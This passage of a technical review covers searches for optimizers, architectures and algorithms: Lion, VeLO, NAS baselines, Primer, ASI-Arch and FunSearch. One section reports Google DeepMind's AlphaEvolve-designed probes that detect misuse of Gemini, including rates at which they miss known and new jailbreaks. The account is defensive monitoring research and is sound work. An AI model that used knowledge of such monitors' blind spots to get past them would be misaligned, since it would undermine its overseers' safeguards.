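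The training runs Google cared about were more than 10,000 times larger than the ones in the search. A program can be truly better on small tasks but worse on large ones, and new seeds on the same small task will not reveal this. Chen and colleagues call the problem meta-overfitting. To detect it, they ran the search's best programs on a task about 500 times larger than the search task. In one search, results on the larger task began to decline only 15% of the way through, while scores on the search task kept rising. In another, the decline began at about 90%, and that search produced a better optimizer.

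The team therefore tested each promising program on a task ten times larger than the original. Only those that beat the baseline went on to a task 100 times larger.

People then edited the surviving program, which still contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a step that limited the size of the gradients. The hyperbolic cosine had no effect because the next cycle overwrote its result. Removing the arcsine and the limit did not reduce quality. Three other lines divided a number by the square root of its square, which always gives +1 or −1, so the team replaced them with the sign function.

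One edit changed the rule slightly. The program updated its memory through two averages with constants 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues round these to 0.9 and 1.1, which combine into a single average with the constant 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The unrounded constants give 0.997, which keeps past gradients in memory about three times as long. The published optimizer is therefore a simplified version of what the search found, and the evidence for it comes from tests of that simplified version.

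### One step of AdamW and one step of Lion

For a single weight w, let g be its current gradient, m the memory of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, which pulls the weight towards zero. Leaving out two small corrections in AdamW, the rules are:

| Step | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Mix new gradient with memory | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Track typical size of gradient | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | (none) |
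| Choose direction and size | u = m / √v | u = sign(c) |
| Update memory | (already done) | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η(u + λw) | w ← w − η(u + λw) |

Lion's sign function is unusual because, apart from weight decay, it moves every weight by exactly η at every step, whether the gradient is huge or almost zero. Suppose one weight's gradient keeps flipping between +1 and −1, so there is no consistent reason to move the weight. In AdamW, the flips nearly cancel in m while √v stays close to 1, so the weight moves by only about 0.05η per step. In Lion, the newest gradient determines the sign of c, so the weight moves back and forth by the full η, about 19 times as far.

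This is why Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW, usually a tenth as large in the settings Chen and colleagues list. The strength of weight decay depends on η × λ, so λ has to rise by the same factor. Larger batches should also help, because averaging over more examples makes accidental flips rarer. In an image-recognition test, AdamW did best with batches of 256 images and Lion with 4,096.

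signSGD, the best-known earlier sign-based rule, had given worse results on image networks. Lion differs from signSGD with momentum in using two constants, 0.9 to compute the step and 0.99 to update the momentum. Chen and colleagues tested simpler rules that use one constant for both. On a mid-sized image network, these reached 79.5% and 79.9% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for AdamW and 80.8% for Lion. *LionMuon* (2026), which combines Lion with a newer optimizer, also supports using different constants. In its tuning runs, every pair of different constants beat every pair of equal ones, and 0.9 and 0.99 did best.

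### What Google claimed and conceded

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised accuracy by up to 2 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and cut computation by a factor of up to 5 for image recognition, 2.3 for image generation and 2 for language models. Lion also stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. One image network that needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW needed 8 with Lion. Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search advertisements.

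Lion's gain over AdamW on ImageNet is smaller when the network is trained with strong augmentation (random alterations to the training images). Accuracy rose from 75.5% with AdamW to 77.4% with Lion without strong augmentation, and from 80.1% to 80.8% with it. Anyone who wants an accurate network would use augmentation, so the smaller gain is more relevant.

Chen and colleagues report such limits themselves. Lion made little difference on an older type of image network, and it probably does no better than AdamW with batches under 64. Most importantly, language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters trained on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens predicted text equally well with Lion and with the baseline optimizer, Adafactor. The Lion-trained models did slightly better on a set of question-answering and writing tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider text prediction the more reliable measure.

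### The theory of bounded weights

Nobody had derived Lion from a mathematical principle, so at first it was unclear what problem it solves. Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion with weight decay λ minimises the loss while keeping every weight no larger than 1/λ in size.

The limit on the weights follows from the last row of the table. Lion replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w plus or minus η. If w is no larger than 1/λ, the new weight is no larger than

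(1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ,

so it stays within the limit. If w starts outside, each step shrinks the excess by at least the factor 1 − ηλ. In one experiment the researchers set λ to 10 for a small image network, and all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 within about 200 steps.

It was harder to prove that the loss gets smaller, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while. The researchers found a different quantity that never rises, known as a Lyapunov function. Once the weights are within the limit, it has the form

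H = loss + k · Σ(|m| − λwm),

where k is a non-negative constant, the sum runs over all weights, and m has the opposite sign to the one in the table. No term in the sum can be negative, because λw lies between −1 and 1. When the steps are very small, H falls until the system settles at a point where no small permitted change improves the loss. The researchers found this function by working backwards from inequalities they needed, "with some guesswork".

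The theory also explains what weight decay does in Lion. For example, the loss (x − 1.5)² + y² is lowest at x = 1.5. With λ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum, but with λ = 1.5 the limit is about 0.67 and Lion has to stop there. Raising λ too far therefore changes the solution Lion reaches.

Other researchers have built on this work. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches such a settled point at the same worst-case rate as plain gradient descent on random batches. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the analysis to Muon, a human-designed optimizer for whole matrices of weights. Muon adjusts its update matrix so that the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors are all close to 1, much as Lion gives each number in its update a size of 1. Muon's weight decay limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

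None of these proofs shows that Lion trains a language model faster than AdamW does. That takes experiments.

### Tuning the baseline

Every optimizer has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a person chooses before training. A team with a new optimizer has an incentive to tune it well, but may copy AdamW's settings from an older project. If the team tries 30 equally good settings for its optimizer and one for AdamW, the best of the 30 will look better by about two standard deviations of the noise, purely by chance. Bad settings for AdamW can add much more to the gap.

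Many papers had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) changed only the learning rate in this recipe and made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Papers had claimed twofold speed-ups for several new optimizers, but a well-tuned AdamW could achieve the same speed-up over the same weak baseline.

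Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. In this study the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, so any shared value would put one of them at a disadvantage.

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter. The tuning had three phases:

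1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values change with scale, and retuned only those on six larger combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to predict settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. In a check with AdamW, the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss that a full search found.

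To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data. If another optimizer reached a certain loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 12 billion, the speed-up was 1.2 times. They used only the loss at the end of training, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Lion was at most 5% slower and occasionally faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size, and the researchers did not include it in the 1.2-billion-parameter runs. They measured speed in tokens, which left out Lion's lower memory use and faster steps. Google measured those steps as 2% to 15% faster, which could make up for a 5% loss. Lion is therefore a reasonable way to save memory, but these results don't show the twofold speed-up that Google saw on one language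 dataset.

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) reached a similar view of Lion after training 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of GPU time. The researchers expected sign-based rules like Lion to do poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. With batches of 262,000 tokens, Lion matched AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters, and it did better than AdamW in another test with a longer warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Google's claim about large batches therefore held up on the smaller model, but Lion fell behind AdamW on a model with 720 million parameters, despite batches of a million tokens.

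The two groups disagreed about other optimizers. Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size and partly to how each group tuned the learning rates. Even careful benchmarks can thus rank optimizers differently under different test conditions.

### Comparisons from 2026

In later results, Lion performs close to AdamW, usually slightly worse. The table gives the final losses from *LionMuon* and from *MARS* (2024), which introduced the MARS optimizer. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

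| Source and test | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MARS*, GPT-2 large | 2.568 | 2.565 | 2.606 |
| *LionMuon*, FineWeb text | 3.548 | 3.567 | 3.528 |
| *LionMuon*, second tuning sweep | 2.868 | 2.889 | 2.838 |

Lion is within about 0.02 of AdamW each time, while Muon moves from last place to first. Tuning can matter more than either difference. In one example from Wen and colleagues, changing AdamW's warm-up and batch size lowered its loss by 0.035.

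Lion is also easy to mistune. In the second *LionMuon* sweep, raising the learning rate by one step increased Lion's loss from 2.889 to 4.407. *PowerStep* (2026) reports that Lion performed nearly as well as AdamW at the lower learning rate Lion's developers recommend, but became unstable at AdamW's. Comparing the two at AdamW's learning rate would have made Lion look much worse than it is. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tunes Lion separately for each of three batch sizes.

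Google's claims about Lion in image generation have held up less well. They concern diffusion models, which are trained to turn noise into data gradually. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimizers on four diffusion tasks. On the only image task, no optimizer beat a well-tuned AdamW. On a text task, training with Lion broke down for two of three random seeds. The networks had at most 137 million parameters, and the study did not repeat Google's experiment on larger images, where Lion had its biggest advantage.

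Muon and SOAP, the optimizers that now beat AdamW most consistently, are matrix methods that people developed from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their program space lacked the functions needed for advanced methods of this kind, so a longer search in the same space would probably not have found them.

Researchers still disagree about how much the matrix methods help large models. Wen and colleagues saw the advantage shrink from about 1.4 times on their smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and extrapolated that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) later reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens. These runs used far more data per parameter than the extrapolation assumed.

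*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tests optimizers under conditions closer to the predicted ones. On a model with 8 billion parameters, a new variant of Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the settings for both were chosen by hand. At 1.2 billion parameters, with systematic tuning, the variant was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. The earlier extrapolation therefore doesn't hold for every Muon-type optimizer.

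A small study shows how to keep luck and unequal tuning out of a comparison of optimizers. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and Muon on two language models and two image tasks. They chose the best settings using one seed, then trained with five new seeds, starting both optimizers from the same initial weights each time. They set all the analysis rules before looking at the test data, which they used only once.

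With equal amounts of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW's average loss over the run was 3% to 7% lower on language. Muon's more complicated calculations took more than half the training time. The tests used tiny models and basic code on one chip, and faster code would change the equal-time result. Both rankings are correct for their own conditions, so a claim that one optimizer is "better" means little unless it states what was held equal.

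Tuning effort matters too. With only one of the 23 settings tried, picked at random, the expected result was 14% worse than the best for Muon and 8% worse for AdamW. With ten tries, both gaps were below 1%.

Searches for new optimizers involve the same choices about tuning and scale. *CliffSearch* (2026), a search with AI agents, scores all its candidates with the same hyperparameters. This saves compute, but it favours rules that happen to suit those settings. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents its search as independent support for Lion, because it also arrived at a sign-based rule. That rule evolved on training runs of only 500 steps and had not yet been tested on longer ones. In *OPTScientist* (2026), agents propose optimizers in a restricted programming language that rules out many invalid programs, and a reviewing step scores the results. Optimizers found by any of these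 searches still need a fresh test at a larger scale.

### VeLO, an optimizer nobody can read

Lion fits in eight lines, so people could simplify it, prove theorems about it and work out why its learning rate has to be low. People can't study VeLO in these ways because it is itself a neural network. For each layer of the network being trained, one part of VeLO produces the parameters of a small network, which calculates the change to each weight. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, trained it on thousands of small learning tasks. According to Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, this took 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on a single chip.

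VeLO was meant to free users from ever having to tune an optimizer again. It has no hyperparameters, and Metz and colleagues reported that it was at least 4 times as fast as Adam (AdamW's predecessor) with a tuned learning rate on half their test tasks, and more than 16 times as fast on over 14% of them. If these speedups held for new tasks, the compute saved by other people using VeLO would make up for the enormous amount used to train it.

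Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark: recognising images, predicting advertisement clicks, reconstructing medical scans and classifying molecules. They compared it with five standard optimizers at default settings. Leaving those optimizers untuned should have helped VeLO.

VeLO does have a hyperparameter. The user must enter the number of training steps in advance, and VeLO adjusts its pace accordingly. With the full number, it reached the target for training performance on the molecule task but ran out of time on the click task. With 75% of that number, it reached the target on the click task but not on the molecule task. A user would have to try several values for each task.

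The speed results were mixed. MLCommons measures how long an optimizer takes to reach a target on each task, and an optimizer that is fastest on every task scores 1. For performance on the training data, which Metz and colleagues had trained VeLO to improve, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. Adam reached all four targets, while VeLO reached only the one for molecules and took 42% longer than Adam to do so.

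VeLO did better on data the networks had not trained on, scoring 0.71 against 0.49 for the best standard optimizer. It reached three of the four targets. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was partly accidental. Several of the networks were starting to memorise their training data, and VeLO's slower steps made it stop earlier. If so, stopping a standard optimizer sooner could give the same benefit.

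Four tasks are too few to settle how well VeLO does in general, and this scoring counts a near miss as a failure. But VeLO was supposed to work on unfamiliar tasks without tuning, and even a few clear failures matter for that claim. Rezk and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the original ones. The original test tasks resembled VeLO's training tasks, and the tuned Adam in the original comparison may have been weaker than Adam with its default schedule for lowering the learning rate.

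Researchers have since found ways to train such optimizers with less compute. *Celo2* (2026) describes one that needed orders of magnitude less training than VeLO and beats it on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Some learned optimizers still transfer poorly to larger models. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that its optimizer, trained on four tiny image tasks, adapted less well to different model sizes than strong hand-designed optimizers did.

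## Re-measuring claimed gains: neural architecture search

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. In *Neural Architecture Search*, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divide the search for new architectures into the search space, the search strategy and the method of estimating performance. The published result is usually a single figure, such as 97% accuracy on a set of test images. The search accounts for only part of that figure, because people designed the search space and wrote the training recipe, which includes the length of training and the random alterations to the images. In 2019 three groups measured how much the search itself had added and found that, for many methods, it was very little.

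### Separating the space, the method and the recipe

In one widely used search space, the program designs a small cell with eight nodes for a language model. Each node takes its input from one earlier node or from the cell's own input, and applies one of four simple functions. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on up to eight, which gives 8! × 4^8, or about 2.6 billion, different cells. But people chose the number of nodes, the four functions and the rest of the network. If they chose well, a cell picked at random may work almost as well as the best one.

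A reviewer can measure each contribution by changing one thing at a time:

- For the search method, compare the architectures it found with random ones from the same space, using the same recipe.
- For the recipe, train the same architectures in two different ways.
- For the space, compare random architectures from two spaces, using the same recipe.

Each comparison needs several random seeds, since the winner's curse affects architectures as much as optimizers.

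The fairest baseline for a search method is random search with the same computing budget, which tries as many random architectures as the budget allows and keeps the best. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the best of k random architectures should on average be in the top 100/k percent of the space. For 300 architectures, that is the top 0.33 percent.

### Random search with a proper budget

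Early comparisons gave random search few tries. The papers introducing ENAS and DARTS, two leading methods, compared them with random architectures, but the ENAS paper used only one and the DARTS paper used 8 on text and 24 on images. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS. They trained each candidate briefly, trained the best quarter four times as long, and repeated the selection. This let them test more than 300 architectures on text and more than 700 on images.

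| How the architecture was chosen | Text (perplexity) | Images (error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 or 24 tries | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random, over 300 or 700 tries | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random, with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better in both columns. DARTS's lead over random search fell from 3.5 points to 0.5 on text and roughly halved on images.

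Weight sharing trains one large network that holds weights for every possible architecture, so each candidate can use those weights instead of training its own. On images, this cut the time needed to try an architecture from 4 GPU-hours to less than a minute. Random search with weight sharing beat DARTS on text with a perplexity of 55.5 (lower is better), but when Li and Talwalkar repeated the experiment with new seeds, they got 56.5. The difference between these two runs is larger than the difference between random search and DARTS, so the text results do not show which method is better. On images, DARTS kept a small lead over random search with weight sharing, which averaged 2.92% error over six runs.

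Weight sharing can also mislead a search. In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared leading search methods with random selection and found that the two performed similarly on average. They also found that sharing weights distorted the ranking of candidates so much that it no longer reflected their true performance. Short training runs can misrank candidates too. Of four DARTS architectures that Li and Talwalkar trained, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600.

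Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced search methods at major conferences since 2018. Only six came with code for both the search and the final training, and none of those included the random seeds, so nobody could exactly repeat any of the 12 results.

### Why random architectures did so well

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset they trained eight architectures that the method had found and eight random ones from the same space, all with the same recipe, and calculated

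relative improvement = 100 × (search accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy.

In 13 of the 40 cases, the search did worse than random choice. The median improvement was 0.24%, and only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets.

The training recipe made far more difference than the search. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, random architectures from the DARTS space gained over 3 percentage points of accuracy when Yang and colleagues replaced a plain recipe with an elaborate one. No search added more than 0.69 points on that dataset. With the elaborate recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. Anyone who compared a new architecture trained with the elaborate recipe to an old one trained with the plain recipe would have credited the search with the recipe's 3 points.

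The search space left little room for a search method to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The average was 97.03%, so even the best architecture was only about half a point above it. Replacing the permitted operations with deliberately poor ones lowered the average by just 0.18 points, so the hand-designed layout of the cells probably accounted for most of the accuracy.

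When candidates are this close, the random seed can determine which one ranks first. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, with different seeds, and each one's accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so about 74% of pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

These findings apply to narrow spaces full of good architectures, and search can do better elsewhere. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compares 20 architectures from a trained search policy with 20 random ones on the task of labeling each part of an image. The policy's choices scored reliably higher, even after longer training.

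Later work has adopted many of these checks. The 2023 survey strongly recommends random search as a baseline for new methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares its results with random search and fully retrains the eight best candidates. *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still searches with shared weights, but reranks the candidates independently before training the winner at full size.

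### Primer: an evolved design that partly held up

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched a much more open space for a version of the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, that needs less computation. The search program could combine basic functions such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication. Most of this space is useless. Of random programs as long as a Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search started from copies of the Transformer. It tried about 25,000 variations, and the team retrained the best 100.

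So and colleagues separately tested the winner's many changes to the Transformer. Multiplying certain values by −1.12 made no difference, and calculating part of the attention step from shared weights generally made the model worse. A wider inner layer helped small models much more than large ones. Two changes gave the most reliable gains.

One is the squared ReLU. A Transformer's feed-forward layers use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Primer squares the result:

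f(x) = max(0, x)²,

so −2 becomes 0, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 3 becomes 9.

The other is a small convolution in the attention layers. There, each token has a query, a key and a value, and the model compares queries with keys to decide which tokens' values to use. Primer mixes each of these with those of the two preceding tokens. For one number q in the query of token t, the new number is

q′(t) = a·q(t) + b·q(t−1) + c·q(t−2),

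where the model learns a, b and c during training.

There was good reason to doubt that such changes would work outside the code where the search had found them. Seven months earlier, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) had rebuilt dozens of published Transformer changes in one code base and trained them with one recipe. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The Evolved Transformer, found in an earlier search led by So, had a higher final loss than the ordinary Transformer (1.863 against 1.838). It did slightly better on a language-understanding test but much worse at summarising.

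Narang and colleagues considered whether their own code or settings were at fault. They asked the developers of 12 changes to review the rebuilt code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 settings for one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Two helped, but neither enough to match the ordinary Transformer. They advised testing any new change in several unrelated code bases, without retuning it for each.

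So and colleagues tested Primer in three code bases at default settings. It needed at most 1/1.7 of the ordinary Transformer's computing on the original task, and it kept a similar advantage on larger datasets. The headline figure was higher still, a 4.2-fold saving over T5, an established Google model. That comparison also included an improved Transformer with better components that people had designed:

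| Perplexity reached | T5 (chip-hours) | Improved Transformer | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Most of the 4.2-fold saving came from improvements that people had already made. Compared with the improved Transformer, Primer saved 17% at the easier target and half at the harder one. The saving depends on the target because learning curves flatten, so a slightly better score late in training takes many more hours. So and colleagues warn that training the baseline for longer than necessary can exaggerate a speed-up, and they copied T5's published training run exactly to avoid this.

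An outside group, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), later tested the squared ReLU in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a modern 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer with each of 19 changes, using the same recipe, and measured average accuracy on 12 tasks. The squared ReLU scored 48.78%, while the baseline averaged 48.29% over three seeds. The gain is 2.36 times the baseline's standard deviation between seeds. A useless change would produce a difference that large about 1.8% of the time. Multiplying by 19 to account for the number of changes tested gives 35%, so the gain is not statistically significant.

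With 3 billion parameters, the squared ReLU was 0.9 points ahead, but each model was run only once. All seven promising changes that finished training at this size beat the same baseline run, so an unlucky seed in that run could have made all seven look better. The evidence suggests a small gain but doesn't prove it. The baseline was harder to beat than T5 because it used SwiGLU, a stronger activation function than ordinary ReLU.

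SwiGLU remains part of what Zhao and colleagues call the standard design for open models. Some models use the squared ReLU, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models (2024). Moonshot's Kimi Linear (2025) applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values, although in a different type of attention layer.

### ASI-Arch and its 106 architectures

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) announced that their AI system, ASI-Arch, had run 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and discovered 106 architectures that set new records. All were forms of linear attention, which requires computation proportional to the length of a text rather than to the square of that length.

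Because of the winner's curse, the number of winners is weak evidence by itself. If all 1,773 candidates were as good as the baseline, about half would score above it by luck, and about 40 would beat it by two standard deviations of the noise. Retraining the 106 winners with new seeds would show how many stay ahead, and comparing them with random variations on the same starting design would show how much the AI's choices added.

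The small size of the experiments is another concern. The budget averages about 11 GPU-hours per experiment, while each of Zhao and colleagues' runs with 1.2 billion parameters took about 128 hours of chip time. Even gains in those larger runs did not always hold at the next size up. Only two of their 19 changes gave a significant improvement at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those made training break down at 3 billion with all three seeds. AlphaGo's public match wins against human champions were a much clearer test than a lead in small training runs.

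### AlphaEvolve and the misuse probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect misuse of Gemini, the company's language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers Gemini calculates while processing a prompt. These probes estimate whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and they take far less compute to run than a second language model. Earlier designs often failed on long prompts, which take a lot of compute to train on. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

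AlphaEvolve started from a standard attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. Its evaluator combined false alarms and missed attacks into one weighted error. The researchers also designed new probes by hand. In the table, "jailbreaks" are attack requests reworded to get past safeguards.

| Probe | Weighted test error | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed |
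|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.53% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Evolved | 2.53% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Hand-designed, chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Hand-designed, another version | 2.50% | 1.7% | 3.6% | 23.0% |

To test whether 2.53% was reliably better than 2.64%, Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and repeatedly resampled the results. The chosen hand-designed probe beat the evolved one 51% of the time, about what chance would produce, but the evolved probe beat its starting point more than 96% of the time. The search had therefore made a real improvement, about as large as the one people made by hand.

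The weighted error also hides a weakness. The search's score left out jailbreaks, and the evolved probe missed nearly five times as many known jailbreaks as the original probe did. It caught more new jailbreaks, so someone choosing between the two would have to decide whether missing known or new jailbreaks matters more.

The gains on test data were smaller than the search scores had suggested. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they reduced the noise by training each candidate with several seeds. They also simulated a simplified search, with random improvements and random measurement errors, to decide whether the additional seeds were worth the extra computing.

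Both evolved programs that the team studied used an idea that the researchers also used. They relied on the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them, so a short attack could not disappear in a prompt of a million tokens. The program from early in the search did little more than this and had a test error of 2.87%. The final program added complicated steps and had an error of 2.53%.

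The comments in the code also grew stranger late in the search. Those in the best programs described "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", which the researchers found hard to understand. They suspect the cause was one of their own prompts, which asked the model for "a crazy idea" that nobody else would think of. Comments don't affect what a program calculates, so a reviewer has to work out what such a probe does from the code itself.

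## Working out why a discovered program works

Tests can show that a program works under certain conditions before anyone knows why it does. Knowing why lets people predict where the program will fail and extend the idea to problems the search never covered. For example, AlphaDev's three-item sort passes its 13 tests whether or not anyone understands it, but only someone who knows why the instruction AlphaDev removed is unnecessary can tell that the later steps may sort incorrectly if used without the earlier ones.

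Researchers have several ways to look for an explanation, and they usually try the easier ones first:

1. Simplify the code by deleting parts that never affect the result.
2. Ablate it, which means removing or changing a working part and measuring what that costs.
3. Look for symmetry, such as a reordering of the coordinates that leaves the result unchanged.
4. Restate the program in terms specialists already know, so that existing theorems apply to it.
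5. Prove a general statement that covers cases nobody has tested.

Lion went through several of these steps before other researchers proved what problem it solves.

### The symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, with no three on a line, by evolving a priority function that gives each of the 3^8 = 6,561 grid points a number. A fixed program then went through the points from highest priority to lowest and added each one that did not complete a line.

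The list of 512 points gives little idea of why the set is so large, but the priority function contains a clue. A point's priority depends partly on whether its entries match at positions equally far from the start and the end. This made Romera-Paredes and colleagues think of reflections, and they simplified the program by hand until they had an explicit construction. The construction shares some properties with the Hill cap, a 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

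Reading another program led to a bigger advance. Mathematicians want to know how fast cap sets grow with the dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest one in n dimensions, they study the capacity C, the least number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds. The 512 points show only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, and earlier work had already reached 2.2180. To beat that, the team searched for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set is a collection of lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, that meets two conditions:

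- Every list has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two lists have them in exactly the same positions.
- For any three lists, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, or two zeros and a non-zero number.

With n = 12 and w = 7, FunSearch found a set of the maximum size, 792 lists, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the discovered code treated the positions in four groups of three, one of which was 0, 4 and 8. They checked the set and found that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged.

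They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. For n = 12 and w = 7 there are 101,376 possible lists, but the rotations group them into 2,432 families, and a symmetric set contains either all of a family or none of it. The smaller search space let the team go up to n = 24, where FunSearch found a set of 237,984 lists, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The result holds even if the best admissible sets are not symmetric, because anyone can check the set FunSearch found. The new bound is still far from the best upper bound, 2.756.

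### A bin-packing rule beside best fit

In online bin packing, best fit puts each arriving item into the bin that will have the least space left. FunSearch evolved a different rule for bins of capacity 150 and items of 20 to 100 units. It scores each bin by the space that would remain after adding the item:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
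| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The program puts the item into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if there is a tie. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the program never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left. It accepts only a very tight fit or a loose one. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) point out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that five of the program's eleven branches therefore make no difference.

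Suppose items of 60, 80, 90 and 70 arrive in that order:

| Item | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bin A, 90 left | Bin A, 90 left |
| 80 | Bin A, 10 left | Bin B, 70 left |
| 90 | Bin B, 60 left | Bin A, 0 left |
| 70 | Bin C, 80 left | Bin B, 0 left |

Best fit wastes 10 units in bin A, because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved rule opens a second bin early and later fills both exactly. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed this strategy and explained that it avoids leaving small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

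Herrmann and Pallez worked out that the strategy helps when many more items are still to come and few of them are small. If only the 60 and the 80 arrive, best fit uses one bin and the evolved rule uses two. With 60, 80 and 10, best fit fills one bin completely and the evolved rule again uses two. In their experiments, the evolved rule did worse than best fit on average with fewer than 90 items, and about 2% better with 500.

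They then rewrote the idea as a rule with two thresholds. If some bin would have at most a units left after taking the item, the rule uses best fit. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have at least b units left, opening a new one if necessary. With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule beat FunSearch's by 0.71% on average. Tuning it took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model. Because the rule is simple, its weakness is also easy to calculate. If every item is tiny, it stops filling each bin when about 24 of the bin's 150 units are left, so it needs about 19% more bins than necessary.

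### The rule that failed on other instances

FunSearch evolved another rule for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which often resembles real scheduling data. For an item of size s and a bin with b units free, this rule calculates

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

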